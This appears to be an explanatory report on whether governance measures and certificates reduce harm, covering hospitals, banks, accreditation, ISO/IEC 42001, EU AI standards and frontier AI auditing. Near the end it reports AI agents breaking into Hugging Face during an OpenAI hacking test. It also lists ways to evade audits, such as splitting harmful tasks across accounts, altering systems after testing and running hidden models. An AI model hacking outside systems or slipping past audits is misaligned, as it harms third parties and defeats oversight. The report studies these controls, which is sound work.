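In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) studied how hospital boards might affect patient care. They scored boards and front-line management at hospitals in the United States and England, 103 of them according to Healthcare Finance News. Hospitals with better boards had better management, which was in turn associated with better care. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it more closely.

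The word "strongly" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Hospitals with above-average boards scored 2.98 out of 5 for management and the others 2.70, according to Relias Media. Hospitals whose boards scored one standard deviation higher had management scores about 0.3 higher. If that figure is a simple correlation, differences between boards account for about 9% of the variation in management scores. A good chief executive could also have improved both the board and the management. The FDA's scores for management commitment at drug factories rest on the same assumption, that leaders' attention affects how staff do their work.

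Jha and other researchers surveyed 171 English board chairs, and 132 replied. The English chairs had more expertise in quality than American chairs and spent more of their time on it, but their boards' engagement was generally less closely related to their hospitals' performance. This may be because differences between boards matter less once most boards pay some attention to quality.

Chairs in both countries also greatly overestimated the quality of their own hospitals. An auditor will therefore learn little by asking a chair how well the hospital is doing, and would do better to check the information the board receives before each meeting against the hospital's own data.

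Patients at Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England suffered years of poor care in the late 2000s. According to *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*, the case raised serious concerns that boards were relying on outside checks and audits at the expense of wider questions about patient care. Certification could make this worse if directors treat a certificate as proof that they needn't check for themselves.

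### Bank directors who understood finance

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and performed worse during it. This is nearly the opposite of what many reformers argued after the crisis, when they blamed bank boards on which too few people understood finance.

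An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), explains the method and covers banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets between 2003 and 2008. A director counted as an expert if they had made a career in a financial institution, held a finance job at another kind of company, been a professor in a subject such as economics or accounting, or worked as a professional investor. Only 22% of independent directors were experts in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none. JPMorgan Chase, which came through the crisis better than most of its rivals, had two experts among its 12 independent directors.

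Bank shares in the sample lost 40% of their value on average in 2007 and 2008. Shares in banks with one standard deviation more expertise on their boards fell by about a further 5%. After the researchers adjusted for property lending, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits, this relationship disappeared across the full sample but remained among the larger banks. Large banks with more experts also had less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They did not lend more against property, so expertise was apparently linked more closely to how a bank financed itself than to what it invested in.

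These are correlations, and a bank already inclined to take risks may recruit directors from hedge funds. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans, but that rules out only one way a bank's appetite for risk could affect who joins its board. They note that Fernandes and Fich, who measured expertise as years of banking experience, got very different results. Only 12% of the experts in Minton and colleagues' sample were commercial bankers, so their findings may have more to do with investors and finance executives than with people who know how a bank fails.

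#### Whose losses the directors count

Even so, experts might have a good reason to favour risk. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes depositors 95, which leaves 5 for the shareholders. A safe plan is certain to raise the assets to 101, which would leave the shareholders with 6. A risky plan has equal chances of producing 115 or 85. If it succeeds, the shareholders get 20. If it fails, they get nothing and the government's deposit insurance covers the 10 that the bank can't repay depositors.

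On average, the risky plan gives the shareholders 10 and costs the insurer 5. Its average result is 100 instead of 101, so it is worse overall but much better for the shareholders. A director who doesn't understand the plan might block it out of caution, while an expert loyal to the shareholders can work out that they gain from it.

In a 2011 summary of their research, Minton and colleagues suggest this explanation, based on the directors' legal duty to shareholders. They also suggest that experts are more comfortable with complicated financial products, but they tested neither explanation.

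Evidence from German cooperative banks offers some support for the second explanation. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 of these banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on the board took more risk and performed no better. Their members generally can't sell their shares at a profit, so they gain little when a risk succeeds. Froneberg and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards.

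Under either explanation, adding experts doesn't by itself make a board more cautious. Directors use their knowledge to pursue the goals of their job. If a certifier wants expertise to reduce harm to outsiders, it should check that at least some of the experts have a duty to prevent that harm and can't lose their seats for carrying it out. In the American sample, boards with a larger share of independent directors took less risk, perhaps because those directors paid more attention to regulators.

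### Six measures of a risk officer's standing

A chief risk officer monitors risks to the whole bank, including those that individual trading desks have no reason to mention. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether it matters how much power this officer has. They read the annual filings of 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and recorded six facts about each group for every year from 1994 to 2009.

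| Item in the index | Average across all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 81% |
| The risk officer is an executive of the bank | 40% |
| The risk officer is one of the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 31% |
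| The risk committee met more often than the average for all banks that year | 44% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six into a single score with principal component analysis. The score is a weighted sum,

$$\text{RMI} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_6x_6,$$

where each $x$ is one of the items, on a standardised scale, and the method chooses the weights $w$ so that the score captures as much as possible of the variation the six items share. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide which item mattered most. But the weights reflect how the items vary together, not how well each one predicts losses.

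Pay was the hardest item to measure, because American companies have to disclose it only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer wasn't among them, the researchers assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth. If the bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay when they could. This substitution makes weak banks look stronger than they were. When the researchers gave banks without a risk officer a zero instead, the results became stronger.

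#### What the index predicted

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). Tail risk was typically 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns.

From 1995 to 2010, banks with a score one standard deviation higher had 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. For a typical bank, that means an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on its worst days instead of 4.7%, which is a useful reduction but would do little to protect it from collapse.

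Careful banks may simply hire strong risk officers and also avoid dangerous bets. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks that suffered badly when Russia defaulted in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following decade. They did not strengthen it any more than the others did, so the experience seems not to have changed their attitude to risk.

To remove the effect of permanent differences in culture, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. They also used an instrumental variable, which was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Stronger risk management was still linked to lower tail risk in both tests. But banks of similar size may have changed in other ways at the same time, and the researchers think both explanations are partly true.

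#### The title and the power

All the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so an auditor who checked only for the job title would have passed every bank in the year the financial system nearly failed. Minton and colleagues' 2010 draft found that neither a risk officer nor a separate risk committee was associated with less volatile shares, and ACCA's *Corporate governance and risk* reports that having a risk committee had no significant effect on how much risk companies took. Lehman Brothers had a risk officer but moved her to a job dealing with regulators in 2007, the year before it went bankrupt.

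Ellul and Yerramilli also split the index into two parts. The risk officer's relative pay mainly predicted profits during the crisis, while the experience and activity of the board's risk committee mainly predicted fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. Neither part was significant on its own when they compared each bank with itself over time, so a certifier can't tell from the study which single item to require.

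Financial experience was associated with more risk when researchers measured it across the whole board, but it was part of what predicted less risk when they measured it on the risk committee. The two studies used different banks and definitions, and nobody has tested whether the committee's responsibility for overseeing risk explains the difference. The results are consistent with the idea that experts reduce risk only when they are responsible for safety.

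*Risk governance*, a later study of American banking groups, also supports giving boards specific tasks. Banks whose boards adopted practices for setting a risk appetite (how much risk the bank will accept) had lower tail risk and performed better.

### A surgical checklist in a trial and in a province

A safety review should stop people from proceeding until they have dealt with known dangers. Surgical teams do this on a small scale with the World Health Organization's checklist. They pause at three points in an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the incision and the sponge count. The person running the checklist can delay the next step until the team has dealt with every item.

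Alex Haynes and colleagues published the first large trial of the checklist in 2009, covering eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% before the checklist to 0.8% after it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. The trial had no comparison group, however, so these results would also include the effects of anything else that improved in those hospitals.

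Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

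One explanation for the disappointing result is that Ontario's surgeons didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and the patient safety expert Lucian Leape doubted their claims of near-perfect use, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. He is probably right, since a nurse can tick the boxes after the surgeon has started. But the teams in the first trial also skipped some items, so imperfect use explains the difference in results only if Ontario's teams skipped many more.

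Weak training may also have mattered. The eight hospitals in the trial had joined a research project and had help introducing the checklist, whereas many Ontario hospitals were responding to a government policy. Patient Safety Solutions describes a debate about whether the trial's gains came from the checklist or from an accompanying change in culture. A checklist is of limited use if junior nurses will not interrupt senior surgeons, and changing that takes much longer than distributing checklists.

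The third possibility is that the checklist worked and the study was too small to show it. Taken at face value, the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 65 fewer deaths in three months, which nobody would call trivial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, a simple before-and-after comparison needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

operations in each period. With $p_1 = 0.0071$ and $p_2 = 0.0065$, this comes to about 290,000, nearly three times as many as Ontario had.

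Too little data can't be the whole explanation, however. The 95% confidence intervals ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase in the odds of death, and from a 10% reduction to a 3% increase in the odds of complications. Ontario's results are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with one close to the first trial's. Ontario's hospitals also started with less than half the death rate of the trial hospitals, so there may have been fewer mistakes for a checklist to catch. Most likely, the first trial overstated how much a checklist helps in ordinary use.

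A decision to release a new product may take weeks and happen only a few times a year, whereas a checklist for a routine operation takes minutes. A study of 13 hospital board practices is a little closer to the release decision. It found that hospitals that required major new clinical programmes to meet quality criteria performed better, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study Reveals Shortfalls in Hospital Boards' Involvement in Quality Efforts*. This is again only a correlation, and it doesn't show how often hospitals used the criteria to reject a programme.

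### Certifying the whole hospital

Hospital accreditation certifies the hospital itself. American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, can satisfy its safety requirements by hiring a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, or by having a state agency inspect them.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed, using the records of 4.2 million patients. Accredited hospitals did not have significantly lower mortality. They did have slightly fewer readmissions within 30 days for 15 common conditions (Commins, 2018, *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*). Patients at Joint Commission hospitals did no better than patients at hospitals with a different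 private accreditor.

In remarks quoted by Advisory Board (2018), Jha, who also worked on this study, said that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to choose the Joint Commission and that people expect them to have better outcomes. This selection should have made accreditation look good. Jha said the lack of a big effect "really makes you worry".

But every hospital in the comparison had an inspector of some kind. The study shows that a private certificate adds little to what a government inspection achieves, and it doesn't measure how hospitals perform without any inspection.

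Defenders of accreditation cite the wider literature in reply. Pellegrini (2019), writing for the American College of Surgeons, counted 170 published studies with a statistical analysis, of which 135 (79%) favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. He also argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. That is reasonable, but patients should know if a certificate for a whole hospital isn't meant to affect their chances of survival.

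Counting studies also gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), for example, measured whether hospitals followed recommended processes, not whether patients survived, and most of its researchers worked for the Joint Commission. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five did not. All the favourable comparisons of mortality came from the Joint Commission's scheme and a Danish one. Several of them compared hospitals with high and low compliance, which tests whether inspectors can recognise good hospitals but not whether they improve them.

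Studies that follow hospitals over time have produced conflicting results. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes in South Korea fell after hospitals became accredited. It compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so better treatments introduced in those years could explain some of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* is more convincing because it used a comparison group. It found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and a possible increase in deaths. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had started to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, and they doubted that severity explained that rise.

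#### Inspection week

The Joint Commission inspects hospitals unannounced, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. Neither the patients nor the hospitals knew the date in advance, so the two groups should have been alike, and their recorded characteristics were similar.

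Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points. When the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes from the false dates.

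The main estimate implies about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections, with a confidence interval of about 25 to 540. Barnett compared the effect to traffic slowing down near a police car in Harvard Chan School's *Patients' chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*. Nobody knows what the staff did differently. The researchers checked hospital infections, deaths after cardiac arrest and standard indicators of patient safety, and none changed significantly.

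Being watched seems to make staff more careful in ways that save lives, but the improvement disappears when the inspectors leave. With one inspection week every three years, a fall of 0.12 percentage points during that week lowers a hospital's average death rate by less than 0.001 points, far too little for Lam and colleagues to have detected. Inspectors also see the hospital at its best, even when they arrive unannounced, so records from ordinary weeks would give them a fairer picture.

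### What an auditor could inspect

Reporting systems and protection for staff are harder to evaluate than boards, because a good system produces more reports. A hospital with 200 reported errors may be more dangerous than one with 20, or its staff may just report errors more openly. The number of reports is therefore a poor target. *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* lists open communication and non-punitive reporting among the features that researchers associate with safe care. Boeing's internal survey showed that an auditor needs to ask whether staff feel pressure as well as whether they know how to report it.

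The table lists evidence an auditor could ask for at a hospital, a bank or an AI developer. For each item, it gives what is known about outcomes and the easiest way to pass without changing anything.

| Factor | Record to inspect | Outcome evidence | Easiest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board expertise | Directors' careers, committee assignments and written duties | Mixed. Financial experts went with more risk at American banks before 2008 | Appoint a famous scientist with no safety duties |
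| Board safety committee | Minutes, attendance, papers received and decisions changed | Hospitals with a quality committee had lower mortality, but having a risk committee did not predict less volatile bank shares | Hold short meetings at which managers present good news |
| Independent risk officer | Rank, pay, reporting line, and what happened after each objection | Banks with stronger risk management had 5–13% lower tail risk, but by 2008 every bank in the sample had the title | Give the title to someone nobody has to listen to |
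| Review with power to stop a release | Criteria dated before the review, and a list of releases delayed or refused | Hospitals with quality criteria for new programmes performed better. Checklists did very well in a trial and had no clear effect in Ontario | Fill in the form after making the decision |
| Incident reporting | A sample of incidents, traced from report to repair | Canadian builders with better incident investigation had fewer injuries. Reports to hospital boards on corrective action did not predict better care | Define "incident" so narrowly that few events count |
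| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Confidential interviews, and the later careers of people who spoke up | Hospital researchers associate non-punitive reporting with safer care, but its separate effect is unclear | Publish a hotline number and test whether staff know it |

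## ISO/IEC 42001 and the European AI standards

An AI company can already pay an auditor to check some of these records. In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI. Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have since obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, a standard for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act.

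Neither standard limits how dangerous a model may be. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each company decides which risks it will accept. The EU's separate code of practice for the most capable models covers safety in more depth, but no certifier checks whether developers follow it.

### What a company has to do

The requirements are in seven clauses, which have the same titles as those in ISO's other management-system standards.

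| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role (developer, supplier or user of AI), whose expectations matter, and which of its activities the system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and have someone report to top management |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and set objectives |
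| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and keep documents in order |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and controls it has planned |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have managers review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

Clause 6 matters most for safety. Suppose a developer wants to release a coding assistant that criminals might use to write malicious software. Under the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the developer needs criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must work out what could happen to itself, to individuals and to society, and how likely each outcome is. It must also assess the effects of both the intended use and foreseeable misuse.

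The developer then picks controls, such as filtering requests or checking customers' identities, and compares them with a reference list to see if it has missed any. The guidance in the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers 38 controls in nine groups. They include testing, event logs, a way for staff to report concerns, and telling people about incidents. The developer can leave out a control if it explains why in its statement of applicability. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* accordingly tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Finally, a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

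An auditor can check that the developer took all these steps, but the standard contains no risk threshold to compare with the developer's own. If two developers found the same risk in similar models, one could cancel its release and the other could go ahead, and both could keep their certificates.

The company also chooses the scope. If it certifies only one division, "top management" means the people who run that division. A technology company could therefore certify its cloud services without involving its chief executive or the laboratory that trains its models. The leadership clause assigns duties to top management but not to the board of directors, so a certificate doesn't show that the board has a safety committee or any expert members.

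### Who checks the certifier

Certifiers have had their own AI rules since July 2025, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. The standard covers consulting and auditors' knowledge, but according to its contents list, 14 of its 31 pages deal with how long an audit should take, including worked examples. Audit length matters because a certifier can undercut its competitors most easily by spending fewer days on each audit, much as auditors in Gujarat saved money by skipping measurements.

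The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), Britain's accreditor, watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India for its pilot on ISO/IEC 42001. The first group had seven certifiers, and BSI was the first to pass. UKAS says its accreditation confirms a certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency. Nobody in this chain has to test a model, because UKAS examines BSI's audits and BSI examines the client's management.

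UKAS publicised the accreditation in January 2026, two months after BSI (2025) had announced it. It was the first of its kind from UKAS, although *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), a notice from the British testing association BMTA, calls it the world's first. BSI already had one from the Dutch accreditor. The American certifier Schellman had one from the US accreditor, ANAB, by January 2025, when it certified Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2025). Schellman issued some of the best-known certificates, to Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 set AI-specific rules for certifiers.

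In its announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI benefits if buyers insist on accreditation, but the warning is fair because accreditation is optional.

### What Amazon's certificate covers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024. It covered four services, which Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, lists:

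- Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from Amazon and other developers
- Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text

The auditors returned in November 2025 and reported no findings. But the certificate does not show how often a model on Bedrock produces dangerous instructions or how easily someone can get around its safeguards. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* describes the certificate fairly modestly, as independent confirmation that AWS is taking "proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities".

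Auditors also see only a sample of a company's work. EY CertifyPoint (2026) notes the limits of sampling in the small print of the ISO 9001 quality certificate it issued to Google's cloud business, and says the certificate is not meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

Other companies have chosen different scopes. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, while Microsoft reports audits of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. The software company Automation Anywhere has a certificate from A-LIGN (2025) that includes products built on other companies' language models. For those products, the certificate can only concern how Automation Anywhere uses the models, not how they were trained.

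Anthropic's announcement names no products or models, so readers have to look up the certificate to learn its scope. It is unclear whether OpenAI has a certificate. The think tank CEPA lists OpenAI among the certified companies, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy certificates and none for ISO/IEC 42001.

### The European route

The AI Act treats high-risk AI systems as products that must meet legal requirements before they go on sale. These systems include AI for hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act states the requirements in general terms, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards, called harmonised standards, that fill in the details.

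After the Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that they don't. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show compliance another way.

The first of these standards for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management, which was called prEN 18286 as a draft. The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

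| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any organisation that supplies or uses AI | Providers that must comply with the AI Act |
| Aim | Meet the company's own policy, objectives and risk criteria | Meet every duty that the Act places on providers, which is how the draft defines "quality" |
| Meaning of risk | Any effect of uncertainty, good or bad, including on the company's objectives | Includes explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
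| After release | Monitoring, with controls that the company selects | Monitoring of systems in use and reporting of serious incidents |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, once the Commission lists it |

EN 18286 is harder than ISO/IEC 42001 to satisfy by documenting a risk and doing nothing about it. A company whose hiring tool rejects qualified women can't just record that it accepts the risk, because discrimination law and the AI Act still apply. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so companies already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to reuse some of their work. The names will probably confuse buyers, because ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001, but this does not give it the same legal effect as EN 18286.

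The new standard EN 18286 had changed little in law by the time of publication, because the Commission had not yet listed it in the Official Journal, according to an updated guide by the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) nevertheless claims that the standard "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard enters into force, but only the listing creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

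Even then, the presumption will cover only the duty to have a quality management system and part of the duty to prepare technical documents. Companies will need other standards for matters such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging, and CEN and CENELEC had not published these when they released EN 18286.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due to begin in August 2026, partly because the standards were late. Amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

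### When an outsider has to check

For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act doesn't require a notified body. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own system, prepares the documents and signs a declaration that the system complies. AI built into a regulated product is generally assessed under that product's existing approval procedure.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, including those that identify people at a distance, sort them into certain categories or infer their emotions. Their providers can check their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards for the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body must examine the technical documents and the quality management system. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did. Until the missing standards are ready, these providers will depend on notified bodies.

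It is unclear whether any notified body is ready to do this work. In October 2026, 14 months before the new deadline, Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reported that two large certifiers, BSI and its German competitor DEKRA, had not announced a designation under the Act. Governments may have designated other certifiers. In March the Dutch accreditor had recognised DEKRA's competence to assess biometric systems, but a government must also designate a certifier before its certificates count in law.

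### BSI's tests of products

On 14 October 2026 BSI launched three schemes for assessing AI products as well as the organisations behind them. The first follows the Act's procedure for biometric systems. BSI will examine the documents and, where necessary, the model's capabilities and data. Until a government designates BSI, this is only practice for the legal assessment.

The second scheme tests finished applications based on large language models, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents. BSI can measure whether the answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language. It tests the application together with the customer's data, instructions and filters, which is sensible because a reliable model can give bad answers when someone connects it to the wrong documents.

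This is closer to a product standard than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but it mostly measures quality. A chatbot could answer every question about a company's returns policy correctly and still help someone plan a cyberattack. The number of questions also limits what a test can show. If a chatbot gives no toxic answers to 1,000 questions, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of toxic answers, or 3,000 in a million. That bound holds only if the test questions resemble what users will ask.

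BSI's third scheme assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product, and companies that pass get a certificate and a BSI mark. It is based on ISO/IEC 23894 and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance and the NIST framework is voluntary, so BSI presumably had to decide what a company must do to pass. Buyers should ask to see those criteria, because they can't tell what they are from the names of the two documents on the certificate.

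BSI promotes the schemes with a survey in which 67% of business leaders said outside validation would make them trust AI tools more. This suggests that certificates will sell, but the trust is useful only if certified tools are safer.

### The code for the most capable models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. In July 2025 independent experts working with the Commission completed a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance until harmonised standards exist for these models. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations poses this risk. Most of the large Western developers signed the code in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI signed only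 the safety and security chapter.

The developer writes a framework describing how it will identify risks, decide which are acceptable and reduce the rest. Before releasing a model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on that model's risks and safeguards. It must also report serious incidents within days.

The code requires more specific governance than ISO/IEC 42001. A developer has to assign four kinds of responsibility:

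- overseeing the risks, for example through a board committee
- managing them day to day
- supporting and monitoring that work, for example through a risk officer who does not run the business that creates the risks
- checking independently that the whole process works, for example through internal audit

These people need enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. Developers also have to let employees challenge decisions about risk, tell them about the whistleblowing policy every year, and not retaliate against those who speak up.

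This resembles the arrangement at banks with strong risk management, and it would give an auditor plenty to check. But an internal auditor can do the independent checking, and nobody issues a certificate. The AI Office has to judge from documents and the answers to its questions whether the risk officer has any real influence.

The code also requires independent experts to evaluate the models, in addition to the developer's own tests. Developers can skip this outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the requirement most for risks that few people understand.

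### Does the paperwork help?

No study appears to have tested whether AI companies cause less harm after certification. Such a study would be difficult now. The first certificates at large companies are about two years old, and many of the companies most likely to seek them are already the most closely watched. Governments also don't count AI harms by company, as they do with injuries. The Act's incident reports could eventually help if authorities publish them in a form that lets researchers compare certified and uncertified providers.

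The closest evidence comes from injury studies of similar workplace standards, most of which found a benefit. But those management systems mainly had to make employers act on dangers they had understood for decades, such as how forklifts and ladders hurt people, whereas AI developers are still discovering what their models can do.

The usual objection to these standards is that they certify paperwork, and it fits ISO/IEC 42001 rather well, since the company writes the risk criteria, selects the controls and accepts the remaining risk. A company could make a reckless decision and document it thoroughly. The standard also includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

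Defenders reply that an outsider can't check anything until someone is responsible for it and has kept records. The older cases support them. PIP's purchase records could have exposed its fraud, and Boeing had a written record of the simulator test that revealed the danger of MCAS. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave the company "structure" for managing risk, data security and privacy. He has an interest in praising a certificate that customers value, but a young company may well need to be told to record who is responsible for what.

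Records do have to come first, as the defenders say, but neither company's outside checkers saw these records in time, so the records did not protect anyone. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, because it requires companies to show outsiders their list of controls only "as appropriate". Customers or governments could fix much of this cheaply by requiring certified developers to publish the scope of the certificate, the statement of applicability and the criteria for unacceptable risk. Researchers could then see which developers had accepted a risk that others refused.

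## What an audit of a frontier developer would measure

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer decide how much risk to accept, and a certifier can issue the certificate without testing any models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) proposes a much more intrusive audit. Auditors would check whether a developer's statements about safety and security are true, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need access to confidential material, from the models themselves to board minutes.

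The proposal covers developers whose systems are at most a year behind the most capable ones. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), by how much confidence each one justifies. When the proposal came out in January 2026, only a few assessments had reached even the lowest level.

### Why audit the whole company

Outside assessors of AI mostly test models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a test can be right about the model and still mislead people about the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways to make it:

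- The auditor tests the public product while the company runs a riskier model elsewhere.
- The developer later changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the system in use is no longer the one that the auditor tested.
- Parts that are safe alone become dangerous together. For example, a criminal can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts.
- The public service is secure but the stored model weights are not, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

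Unreleased models pose a real risk, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so an audit of its released products would not have covered that model.

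Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Unintended behaviour covers accidents, such as an agent permanently deleting important files. Information security covers the theft of model weights or customer data. Emergent social phenomena covers harms that develop as people interact with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

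The four categories on the list covered all of the 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, that were most recent at the time of the check, except for incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did no serious harm. This is a fairly weak check of the list, because a catalogue of past incidents can't include kinds of harm that have not happened yet. The list also leaves out slower changes that are hard to trace to one company's decisions, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

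### What the auditor would need to see

The audit would cover models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and governance. It would include hardware because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean the company is training or running a model it has not told the auditor about.

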